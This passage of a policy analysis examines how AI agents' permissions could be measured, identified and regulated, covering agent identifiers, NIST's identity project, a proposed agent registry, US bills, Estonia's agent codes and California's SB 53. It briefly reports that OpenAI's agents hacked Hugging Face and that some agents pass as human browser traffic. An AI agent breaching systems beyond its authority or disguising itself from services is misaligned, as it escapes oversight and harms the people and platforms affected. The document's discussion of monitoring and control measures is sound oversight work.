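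Teams that build agents deliberately seem to be more careful. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews. Stein cites its finding that 68% restrict their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. However, only 86 of the respondents had deployed agents, and the result has little bearing on agents that employees install for themselves, which their employers may not know about.

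### Which figures can anyone repeat?

| Quantity | Who can measure it | Measured more than once? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tools published and downloaded | Anyone, from public registries | Yes, monthly to February 2026 |
| Remote servers without authentication | Anyone able to scan for them | One count |
| Approval rules that users choose | The developer | Twice for Claude Code, on different definitions |
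| Share of actions that look irreversible | The developer | One estimate, for Claude |
| Organisations unsure about unsanctioned AI tools | Survey firms | Yes, in 2025 and 2026 |
| Agents holding a particular permission | Developers and deployers | No public figure |

The figures that outsiders can reproduce are the least direct measures of the permissions agents actually have. Anyone could extend Stein's download series, but only Anthropic can report how many Claude Code users have turned off permission prompts, and it could stop reporting this if the figure became embarrassing. It has said it plans to extend its work on autonomy over time.

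Regular publication is practical, since Anthropic (2026) already publishes a recurring series on how people use Claude, the Economic Index. Its June edition added monthly figures for chat, the Cowork agent and the API. A series like this could also include approval settings and the number of connected accounts. Companies that run agents on their own systems would have to supply the count themselves, and many would first need to find those agents.

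## Could agents carry identifiers that show what they are allowed to do?

Agents could carry identifiers that show their permissions, and much of the technology for this already exists. But most proposals focus on identifying who is acting, and one of the most detailed deliberately leaves permissions out. In that design, a service would have to check a separate credential to learn what an agent is allowed to do.

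Identifiers appeal to outsiders such as shops, because a shop only needs information about the agent trying to place an order, not a list of every agent.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. An agent identifier shows other parties that an agent is involved, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring checks the agent's actions as they happen, so that software can flag or block problems. Activity logs record the agent's inputs and outputs, so that investigators can later work out what happened.

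More informative versions of these measures usually intrude more on the user. A bare identifier might be a line in a web request showing that an agent sent it. A fuller one would include an "agent card", which could list the tools and services the agent can access, along with its intended permissions and goals. A shop could learn most of what it wants to know from the card, but the listed services might include a fertility clinic and a divorce lawyer, which few people would want every shop to see.

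Logs can likewise range from high-level summaries to a complete record of the agent's actions. Monitoring can be less intrusive than logging, because software can check an action against a rule, such as a limit on which tools the agent may use, without storing anything. When the paper came out, some cloud providers already offered to monitor for abuse without keeping logs, although Google's version kept them for 72 hours.

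Chan and colleagues leave open how much intrusion is worthwhile. They suggest collecting more information where the activity is riskier, and say it may be desirable to monitor agents involved in financial trading at least as strictly as human traders. They present the measures as options that need more study and do not call for immediate adoption.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), by many of the same researchers, develops the identifier in more detail. It proposes labelling each "instance" of a system, which is roughly one user's chat session. The paper compares this label to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history. A label for the whole product would be too coarse because sessions can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

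The basic version of the proposed identifier has a code for the system and a code for the instance. It also includes or links to the system card, a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created. It doesn't include permissions, though a developer could add them.

A shop can rely on such an ID only if it arrives unaltered, comes from its claimed author and belongs to the agent that presents it. Encryption, digital signatures and a cryptographic link between the ID and the agent's output can largely ensure this. The shop also has to trust the author, which is a social problem that the paper leaves aside. Even a trusted author can make mistakes or let information go out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, so an ID linking to that card would have passed every technical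 check and still given readers old information.

### How a service would check an agent

Suppose a small firm lets its agent order stationery, up to £200 at a time, until the end of the month. The agent tries to order £80 of paper from a supplier. With a well-designed credential, the process would go roughly like this:

1. **The firm delegates the permission.** It approves the arrangement with an issuer that the supplier trusts. The issuer gives the agent a token, which is a short piece of signed data naming the agent, the firm and the orders it may place.
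2. **The agent makes its request.** It sends the token and signs the request with its own private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.
3. **The supplier checks the issuer.** It verifies the signature on the token and confirms that this issuer has the authority to vouch for this agent.
4. **The supplier checks who is behind the request.** The token identifies the firm and the agent separately, so the supplier knows that an agent placed the order and that the firm is responsible for it.
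5. **The supplier checks the permission.** An £80 order is within the limit. The supplier would refuse a £500 order, or a request to change the firm's bank details.
6. **The supplier checks for revocation.** The firm may have changed its mind since it approved the arrangement. The supplier can ask the issuer, or it can accept only tokens that expire within minutes.
7. **Both sides keep a record.** It shows the agent, the firm, the permission the agent used and the result.

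Much of this is ordinary practice for other software. OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets one app use another without the user's password, covers delegation and tokens. Older tokens often carry only broad permissions, such as "can place orders", but an extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more specific ones.

A supplier can check with the issuer before each order whether the agent's permission has been withdrawn. Withdrawal then takes effect at once, but the issuer learns everywhere the agent shops. Relying on short-lived tokens instead tells the issuer less, but the agent can keep ordering for a few minutes after the firm has withdrawn permission.

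In practice, many agents skip most of these steps. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that the US standards agency published in August 2026, reports that people commonly give their own passwords to agents. Developers often give agents long-lived API keys, which typically grant broad access to anyone who holds them. Agents installed on an employee's computer may run under the employee's account. In those cases, the agent looks like a person to the supplier, so step 4 fails before anyone checks permissions.

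### NIST's work covers companies' own agents

NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is encouraging organisations to use the better methods. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards can apply to agents. They asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to limit it to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict the task, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected.

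The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper. But the work is at an early stage. In November, the NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the project as "potential" and invited comments. (The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, now writes "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".)

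On September 15, NIST (2026) announced related final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. They recommend ways for federal agencies and cloud providers to issue, check and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), another post in the agent series, followed on October 27.

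The agent project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples, so it won't oblige anyone to issue identifiers or report permissions. Its initial scope also excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Starting with a company's own agents is reasonable, because the company can control both the agents and the systems they use. But that scope doesn't cover the stationery supplier, who has to deal with somebody else's agent.

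### A registry for everybody's agents

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) gives a detailed design for that harder case. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and Drake submitted this one as an individual. It is not a standard and has no formal standing in the IETF's process. The latest version, 05, is dated October 27, 2026, and expires on April 30, 2027.

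Drake borrows the structure of the domain name system. A governance authority would set the rules and accredit the other bodies. A single registry operator would keep the main database, and competing registrars would enrol agents and issue their tokens. Shops, banks and other services would decide for themselves which agents to accept.

The design ties an agent's identity to hardware where possible. Many computers contain a security chip with a manufacturer-certified secret key that is very hard to extract. To enrol an agent at the highest tier, the registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate and sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer. The registry operator then confirms that no other agent has ever enrolled with the chip and assigns a permanent identifier made of 20 random consonants. A fraudster would need roughly a thousand chips to get a thousand top-tier identities.

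Agents without such hardware can still enrol at lower tiers, down to one that accepts an ordinary software key. Many commercial agents might end up in the middle tiers. A cloud company can create virtual security chips at will, so Drake does not claim that these chips limit the number of identities. OpenAI's dots, which run in the cloud, would probably be in the middle tiers too.

When an enrolled agent visits a service, it presents a token that lasts about five minutes and signs the request with its enrolled key. The service looks up which registrar currently serves that agent, checks that this registrar issued the token, and confirms that the signature is fresh and comes from the enrolled key.

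This carefully addresses whether the same agent has come back, but does not cover what the agent is allowed to do. Drake forbids the registry from storing an agent's capabilities, roles or operator contact details, although the May version had optional fields for an operator's email address and independently verified attributes. The token carries no permissions either, and the agent obtains it in its own name, with no user involved. The stationery supplier would still need another credential to learn who is paying and whether the agent may order anything.

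This separation is sensible because a central record of permissions would quickly go out of date and attract attackers. Drake expects other organisations to issue statements that cite an agent's permanent identifier and describe its permissions or certifications.

The rule on revocation is harder to defend on safety grounds, because no outside body can revoke an agent's identity. Drake wants to prevent any one organisation from erasing it. Whoever controls the agent's keys can retire the identity, and any service can refuse it. The governance authority can withdraw a registrar's accreditation, but that affects every agent the registrar serves, and they can all move to another registrar. As a result, an official dealing with a malfunctioning agent would have to find whoever runs it, or ask one service after another to block it.

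The design is also largely untested, and the governance authority doesn't exist yet. Drake built every implementation listed in the draft: a registrar in beta, and an email service and a chat platform in alpha. The latest enrolment procedure for security chips has run only as a proof of concept, on four chips.

| What the supplier wants to know | Basic ID from Chan and colleagues | Drake's registry | OAuth token with specific permissions |
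|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | The product and the session | A permanent identity | The agent, if it has its own credential |
| Who answers for it? | The developer may be able to trace the user | Not in the record | The user who delegated the permission |
| What may it do? | Not included | Excluded from the record | Listed, for this service |
| How can someone stop it? | Ask the developer to shut it down | Refuse it, service by service | Withdraw the token or let it expire |

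### Permissions beyond a single service

Even the token in the last column shows only part of an agent's access. The supplier can see that the agent may spend £200, but not that it also reads the firm's email, including login codes.

A full agent card would cover more, but it would still omit any permissions that people didn't know they had granted. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authority may come across a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access.

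Some commenters on NIST's post made a related objection. One pointed out that an agent can switch tools, hand work to another agent or find a different route to its goal after someone has approved the task. Each authorisation may be valid even if the sequence as a whole no longer matches what the user wanted. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies argued that systems should establish authority separately for each consequential action.

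Tokens that each cover one transaction partly achieve this. They would stop the agent from turning a stationery order into a bank transfer, but the agent could still place forty permitted orders for unneeded paper unless the firm had also set a monthly limit.

### Copies and sub-agents

Because software is easy to copy, someone can duplicate an agent, restart it from an earlier point or run two versions side by side. It isn't obvious which of them should keep the original identifier.

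Drake's hardware keys solve part of this. If a thief copies an agent's files to another computer, the key stays in the chip, so the copy can't use the original's identity. But several copies on the same computer could use the same key, and malware there may be able to use it too. The registry would lead an investigator to the right identity but wouldn't show which copy acted.

Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for individual sessions. They suggest that if a user goes back and takes a conversation in a different direction, each branch should get its own identifier and a link to the common ancestor. This works only when the developer can see the split. If a user pastes the old conversation into a new session, the link is lost. Detecting this would require comparing users' inputs for similarities, which the researchers think may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. The two approaches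 seem compatible, since an agent could have a permanent identity and a separate identifier for each session.

An agent that starts a sub-agent should pass on only the permissions the sub-agent needs. If the firm's agent starts a helper to compare paper prices, the helper needs to read the catalogue but not to place orders. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to carry information about permissions along a chain of people and agents so that permissions narrow at each step. If a malicious web page then tricked the helper, the helper's credential would not let it buy anything.

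Links between agents and the sub-agents they create would also help investigators. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts many sub-agents, on several companies' systems, to make scam calls. If each sub-agent has to show its identifier to the phone company, the police can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The researchers acknowledge that the police might be able to do the same by tracing internet addresses, in which case identifiers would mainly save time. The scammer could also choose a system that doesn't issue identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that there are no established methods for telling when an agent has created a sub-agent, so the links may be missing even when nobody is trying to hide them.

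### Agents that never identify themselves

The people most worth tracing have the least reason to give their agents identifiers. They can run an agent on their own computer, give it a person's password and leave out any identifier. The AI Agent Index found that some mainstream products already appear to be ordinary Chrome users.

Services can give agents a reason to carry identifiers without banning those that don't. Chan and colleagues suggest that a payment service could limit how quickly unidentified agents make requests. They point to HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, which became normal without central enforcement because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. People who run their own agents would need an easy way to get an identifier. The researchers' model for this is Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing security certificates to websites. Governments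 could also require identifiers for certain uses, such as large payments.

The comparison with HTTPS is encouraging but imperfect, because a browser can easily detect a missing certificate, while a shop often can't tell whether a visitor without an identifier is an agent or a person. Tests for telling them apart are becoming less effective. NIST expects consumers to keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also easy, and work on credentials that link agents to the consumers who use them is at an early stage.

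People can also misuse real identifiers. A user could lend one to someone else, or have an identified agent buy something for someone who isn't allowed to, much as an adult might buy alcohol for a teenager. If an attacker forges an identifier, investigators may accuse an innocent user who cannot prove that the system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation.

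*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that governments could use totals based on identifiers to see how much agents operate in high-risk settings. If the identifiers also listed permissions, a payment company could count how many requests came from agents allowed to spend money, and how many of those it refused. These counts would be a useful measure of exposure, but they would cover only the agents that identified themselves. Those agents are probably better behaved than the rest, so an incident rate calculated from the counts could make agents look safer than they are.

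### Holding someone responsible without exposing them

As people use agents for more tasks, logs of what agents do will reveal more about what their users do. Chan and colleagues worry that governments or companies could use these logs for surveillance, which would be easier than watching people directly because so much activity passes through a few developers. They recommend giving each recipient only the detail they need. A statistics office might get totals, a researcher might get records without names, and an investigator might get a named person's records after showing a compelling need or persuading an independent adjudicator.

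The simplest way to protect users' privacy while keeping them accountable is an identifier that works like a car's number plate. Services see the identifier, but only the developer can match it to a user's account. A hacker could still steal the developer's list of identifiers and accounts, and a government could demand it.

An identifier can also be used to track an agent. If an agent shows the same one to a pharmacy, a bank and a dating site, those services can combine their records, as advertisers do with cookies. Drake acknowledges that a permanent identifier is "intentionally a strong correlator" and can indirectly expose information about the person behind the agent. Under the draft, public lookups never show the operator's contact details, and an agent can choose to have them return only minimal information.

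Selective disclosure offers stronger protection. An issuer checks who the user is and signs a credential containing several facts in scrambled form, such as the user's name, their country and that the issuer has verified them. The agent then reveals only the facts a service needs. A shop could confirm that the agent acts for a verified person without learning who that person is. If the agent reused a credential, two shops could still recognise it as the same one, so the issuer would need to supply new ones. Drake's draft similarly allows an agent to prove a property, such as its hardware tier, without showing its permanent identifier, but doesn't specify how.

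An agent that a shop has banned could use fresh credentials to return looking like a new customer. An issuer could prevent this by giving each verified person one fixed pseudonym per shop. The shop could then ban that pseudonym permanently, and other shops would not recognise it. The ban would apply to the person and therefore to all their agents, so if someone had five agents, one agent's bad behaviour could get the other four banned.

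Someone must also decide whether the issuer keeps a record linking the pseudonym to the person. If it does, investigators can find the user after a serious fraud, but the user's privacy depends on the issuer's security and on the courts. If it doesn't, services can block the agent but may be unable to find anyone to hold liable. Banks already have to check who their customers are, so keeping the record for payments would expose relatively little new information, but there is hardly any reason to keep it for an agent that only looks up recipes.

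## Would a government register or a company inventory close the gap?

Neither would close the gap alone. A company's inventory of its own agents can record their permissions, but none of the current proposals would let outsiders read that inventory. Senator Mark Warner's proposed register would help outsiders, but it would list the companies that provide agents and omit what each agent can do. Estonia has come closest to an official record of permissions, but its plan is still a bill.

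### One purchasing agent

Suppose a building firm buys an agent from a software vendor to order materials. The firm gives the agent its logins for twelve suppliers and lets it spend up to $5,000 a month. One supplier is a huge online marketplace, and the other eleven are ordinary trade suppliers.

A full record would name the agent, its vendor and the employee responsible for it, and list the twelve accounts, the $5,000 limit and the approval rule. It would also name the system that enforces the limit, which can matter more than the limit itself. If the limit exists only in the agent's settings, and the suppliers together offer the firm $40,000 of credit, the agent could spend $40,000 even though the firm authorized only $5,000.

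### Senator Warner's register of providers

Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051, so some reports call it a draft and others say he has introduced it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The bill is mainly about competition. As Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Amazon would have to admit a customer's independent shopping agent on fair terms, and Amazon's own assistant would have to put the customer's interests ahead of Amazon's. An agent's provider must register in return for access to a platform like Amazon.

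The June text, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), requires providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents use the interfaces that large platforms would have to offer. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves when they register (self-attestation). The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The provision doesn't make providers wait for the evaluation before getting access, so they could apparently be registered for six months before anyone checked them. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's press release *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) nevertheless calls it a registry for "trusted AI agents".

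Accounts of what the register would contain also differ. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, expects it to "track designations", which could mean recording which user appointed which agent. The news site CyberScoop reported that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The registration provisions in the June text don't list what an entry must contain or require the FTC to publish the entries. The text does require the FTC to write rules that let a platform verify that a request is made on a user's behalf, and that give users an easy way to withdraw their permission.

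The scheme could still address permissions in other ways. The FTC could set special terms for sensitive settings, including the "authorized scope of delegated access", so it might decide what shopping agents or banking agents may do in general. NIST would identify or develop standards for credentials that carry a limited, revocable set of permissions. Each agent would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to its user on request, unless the user had told it to delete them. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific consent. These measures would help the user and the platform, but none would require anyone to report permissions to the FTC.

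For the building firm, the FTC's list would show the vendor at most. The marketplace might receive a credential stating what the agent may do there. The other eleven suppliers would get nothing, because the bill covers only consumer-facing platforms with more than 50 million US customers. (If the firm had built the agent itself, the firm would count as a provider and would have to register.)

A larger gap is agents that use ordinary websites. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with a platform "as" the user. Perplexity's Comet works this way, and OpenAI's dots do something similar in a cloud browser. The register could therefore miss two of the best-known consumer agents unless their developers chose to use the new interfaces.

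### Inventories under the Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want organisations to keep lists of the agents on their own systems. They introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes NIST standards for finding every agent, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it in real time and cutting off its access.

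The bill would give NIST a year to write standards covering a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" and tamper-proof logs of their actions, according to Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. Most organisations would not have to follow the standards. The sponsors say the bill requires federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Sabin puts it more mildly, saying it "would push for" contractors to meet the standards when they bid for new work.

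In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer compares the bill to the licence plates that let a police officer, or a driver who has just been rear-ended, find out who is responsible. But a licence plate works because strangers can read it and the police can look it up. The sponsors' summary describes no duty to show an inventory to anyone outside the organisation. On that description, the inventory is more like a haulage company's own list of its lorries, which is useful to the company but not to the other driver.

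It is also unclear whether the inventory would include permissions. The standards would cover detecting agents that act outside their approved limits, and a company can't do that without recording the limits somewhere. But the summary doesn't put them in the inventory, so NIST would probably have to decide. This is the most important choice in the bill for anyone interested in access, because an entry reading "purchasing assistant, version 3" would count even though it omits the $40,000.

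Davis Wright Tremaine is more specific and advises companies to inventory their agentic tools, credentials and network access. A list of credentials would include the building firm's twelve supplier logins, even any that the employee who set up the agent had forgotten.

If the firm followed a good version of the standard, it would have a complete entry for the agent and a log of the agent's orders that nobody could alter without detection, but the firm's suppliers and bank would see neither.

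### Identification without a list

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would push software to identify itself to each website it visits, but it would not create a list. Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced the bill on July 23, and it was still in committee two months later, according to Brown's *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (2026).

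The proposed *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (Office of Congresswoman Laurel Lee, 2026) explicitly includes AI agents in its definition of a bot. A bot counts as a stealth bot if it doesn't disclose its identity and purpose in advance. To make that disclosure, a bot would have to send an accurate user-agent string, the label by which software identifies itself to a website, and state what it will do with the page's content.

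Failing to disclose would be illegal only if the bot's access was likely to "damage, impair, or burden" the site's technical or commercial operation. A separate rule would ban intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI, whether or not it burdened the site. The FTC could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and state attorneys general could also sue. But the bill gives the FTC no power to write regulations, so the courts would probably have to decide how much detail an agent must disclose.

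The building firm could probably ignore the first rule, because an agent that orders timber once a week burdens nobody. The second could apply if the agent pretended to be a person, but only to whoever intentionally disguised it. The firm would probably not be liable if the vendor had set the agent up that way without telling it. The second rule could matter to existing agents whose visits look like ordinary Chrome traffic, though the resemblance doesn't prove intent to deceive. Even full compliance would tell the supplier only that an agent had come to buy timber, not how much it could spend.

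The main objection is that legitimate users of bots sometimes need to stay anonymous. Daly and Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, oppose the bill in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn’t Target Bad Bots*. Bailey and Vartanian (2026), in *Breaking the Open Web Won’t Stop the Bad Bots*, cite a Wall Street Journal investigation that used automated collection to analyse more than 31,000 financial disclosures by senior government employees. Brown gives the example of a researcher testing whether a shop shows different people different prices. The shop could change its behaviour if the researcher disclosed the study in every request.

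Bailey and Vartanian accept that heavy automated traffic is a real problem for publishers, and Brown notes that a publisher may be unable to tell a search engine from a data broker. The case for anonymity is much weaker when an agent buys something. A customer normally has to give a name and a payment method, so asking the agent to identify itself takes away little privacy. A rule for agents that place orders, move money or change accounts would provide most of the accountability without exposing reporters who only read pages.

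### Estonia's agent codes

In June 2026, Estonia announced that it would give AI agents their own ID numbers, so that people wouldn't have to hand over their whole digital identity when an agent acts for them (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). The plan also included a log of each agent's potentially harmful permissions, such as making financial transactions, publishing documents or editing code, according to CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes*. None of the American bills clearly puts permissions on an official record in this way.

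The plan has since become a bill, which Estonia's cabinet approved on November 12, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The bill would let people register an "agent code" linking them to the software that acts for them. Teige's account mentions this link but no log of permissions, so the log in the early plan may not have survived.

Estonia's plan is less strange than headlines about legal rights for bots made it sound. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that the plan modestly extends an existing system in which one person can officially act for another. Building on that system is probably the plan's greatest strength, but it also makes the plan hard to copy. The United States has no national digital identity system to extend.

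If the building firm were Estonian, and companies as well as individuals could register codes, the code would identify whoever the agent was acting for. With the original log, it might also show that the agent could make payments. It would include the $5,000 limit or the twelve accounts only if the state divided permissions finely enough. A category such as "financial transactions" would cover both this agent and one that trades shares.

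### The EU database and Singapore's guidance

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, most of it public. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider enters its name, the system's intended purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, and, for most systems, the instructions for use. An agent belongs there only if it does something the Act treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing someone's creditworthiness, so an agent that orders timber would not appear.

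Even for a high-risk agent, the database would reveal little about what it can access. If the building firm used an agent to sort job applications, the vendor would register the product, but the firm would not have to register its own use, because that duty falls on public bodies. Like the AI Agent Index, the entry would describe the agent as it is sold, not the mailboxes or personnel files that a customer has connected to it.

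Singapore's government published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data their agents can use and to keep named people accountable for those agents. A firm that followed it carefully would write down much of the full record for its purchasing agent. But the framework, like the Stop Rogue AI Act, would leave that record inside the firm.

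| Scheme | What would be listed | Who would keep the list | Who could read it | Would permissions appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Providers of consumer agents | FTC | Platforms could check a provider's status; public access unspecified | Not required in the register, though credentials could carry them |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Every agent on an organisation's systems | The organisation | The organisation | Probably, if NIST asks for them |
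| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Nothing | Nobody | Each website would see the agent's own disclosure | No |
| Estonia's agent codes | Agents and the people they act for | The state | Not yet clear | In the early plan |
| EU database | High-risk AI systems | European Commission | Mostly the public | No |
| Singapore's framework | No central list | Each organisation | The organisation | Likely, if firms document the limits it recommends |

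### Who should keep the list?

The best argument for inventories is that the deployer knows how its agent is set up. The vendor knows that its purchasing agent can log in to supplier accounts, but only the building firm knows that it connected twelve of them and set the limit at $5,000. The firm can also act on what it finds by cancelling a login or moving the limit into the suppliers' own systems.

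The Cloud Security Alliance survey suggested that many deployers don't yet have the facts an inventory would record. Their first inventories will probably be poor, but they are still worth making because a company finds its forgotten agents by searching for them.

A more serious weakness is that outsiders can't check an inventory. Suppose the purchasing agent places $30,000 of orders and the firm refuses to pay, arguing that the agent had a $5,000 limit. The suppliers can't tell whether that limit existed before the dispute. Tamper-proof logs would help if they recorded changes to permissions as well as the agent's actions, and if a court or an insurer could see them. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Warner's bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation, so evidence of what the user had allowed would be valuable.

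Outsiders can check a register before a dispute arises. A platform could refuse an agent whose provider hadn't registered, and the FTC could remove a provider whose agents repeatedly mistreated users. Certifiers would assess providers periodically, and the FTC couldn't recognise a certifier that got most of its income from a single provider or platform.

Registers go out of date, however, and permissions change too often to suit one. If a company has 500 agents and each gains or loses one permission a month, the company would have to report about 17 changes a day. A register is better suited to facts that change slowly, such as the provider's name, an emergency contact and the broad kinds of access its agents can have. A company inventory can keep up with the rest if software updates it from the company's login systems.

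Burden is a fair objection to both, though it falls on different people. Someone who writes a shopping agent for personal use would count as a provider under Warner's draft and would have to register it before it could use a platform's interface. Self-attestation could make registration as easy as filling in a web form, but a form that simple would reveal little. Continuous inventories need software that finds agents, and the Stop Rogue AI Act's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell security products. They may well be right that companies need such tools, but NIST should be wary of writing standards that only their customers can meet, since a firm with one purchasing agent could keep a good inventory in a spreadsheet.

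One competition worry about who gets registered is that large platforms might use security rules as an excuse to keep rival agents out. To prevent this, Warner's draft would require platforms to publish their standards and report each denial to the FTC, and it would give providers a right of appeal. The denial reports would be public, minus personal and commercially sensitive details. They might be more informative than the register itself, because they would explain why a platform thought a particular agent was unsafe.

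Publishing permissions would create another commercial problem. If suppliers could look up the building firm's $5,000 limit, one of them might quote $4,900 for materials it would otherwise have sold for $4,200. The supplier only needs to know that the firm has authorised this order, which a credential for a single purchase can prove.

Security is another reason to prefer a company inventory to a public register. A public list of agents that can move money would give attackers a list of targets. A detailed inventory would also help anyone who broke into the company, but an intruder on its machines can already find agents by looking for their configuration files, and the company needs at least as good a list to shut the agents off quickly. The inventory can record that a credential exists and what it allows without storing the password.

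Goodman raises two further doubts about Warner's register. One is that current auditing methods can't reliably record what an agent did and why, especially when several agents interact. This is a strong objection to certifying that an agent has been loyal to its user, but a much weaker one to recording permissions, because nobody has to interpret the model's reasoning to list twelve accounts and a spending limit. Goodman also thinks government pressure could help improve auditing methods.

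The other doubt is about the FTC's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, and Goodman warns that the registration requirement in particular may assume too much independence. By deregistering a provider, the FTC could cut all of that provider's agents off from the major platforms' interfaces, which would be a tempting way to punish a company that had fallen out with the White House. Independent certifiers would be only a partial safeguard, because the FTC would decide which of them to recognise.

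Independent checks could also make inventories more credible without publishing them. An auditor could compare the building firm's list with the logins in use and confirm to the firm's bank or insurer that they match. But Warner's certifiers would assess the companies that provide agents, while the companies that use the agents set the permissions. The sponsors' summary of the Stop Rogue AI Act doesn't mention outside audits of inventories.

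## Do frontier AI laws require disclosure of what agents can access?

None of the three American frontier AI laws requires developers to disclose what their agents can access. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The laws require the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their models. A developer might mention its agents' permissions in that explanation, but it could comply fully without doing so. The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring disclosure, though much of what developers write under it goes only to regulators.

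### Who California's law covers

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

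SB 53 applies only to companies that have used that much computing power themselves, so it does not cover a company that builds agents on somebody else's model, however many agents it sells. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the law covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but probably not companies such as HubSpot and n8n. Those companies sell enterprise platforms, the category with the highest share of missing safety information in the Index.

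Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to third parties, as OpenAI does when it releases one. The term does not cover a bank's use of an agent. A bank that gives an agent access to customer accounts has no duties under the law unless it has trained a frontier model itself.

### What developers have to publish

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. Smaller frontier developers must publish only the basic items in that report.

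| Required content | Would it reveal an agent's permissions? |
|---|---|
| **Framework:** use of national, international and industry standards | Only if the developer adopts a standard on agent access |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | No, they concern what a model is able to do, whatever access it has |
| Measures to reduce risk | Possibly, if limiting the model's tools is one of them |
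| Review before release or extensive internal use | Possibly, if reviewers consider tools |
| Use of outside assessors | No |
| When and how the framework changes | No |
| Security of unreleased model weights | No, this covers who can reach the model |
| Response to critical safety incidents | No, only the procedure |
| Internal governance | No |
| Risks from internal use | Possibly, for the developer's own agents |
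| **Transparency report:** website, contact route, release date, languages | No |
| Types of output | No, since a command that deletes a file is still text |
| Intended uses | Broad hints, such as "managing email" |
| General restrictions on use | Possibly, such as a ban on unsupervised trading |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results, outside evaluators' involvement and other steps (large developers only) | Possibly, if the tests gave the model tools |

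If OpenAI released a new model to run dots, its report on the model could give the release date and supported languages, describe the intended use as general assistance, restate the usage policy and summarise tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The report wouldn't have to mention that a dot can send email or make purchases.

The reports are also poorly timed for tracking permissions. Developers must report only when a model is new or substantially modified, but permissions and approval rules usually change in the product around the model. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. This changed how often people approve the agent's actions, but it probably didn't require a report.

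The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An agent that emptied a building firm's bank account would fall far below that threshold, as would most of the accidents people worry about when they connect an agent to their email.

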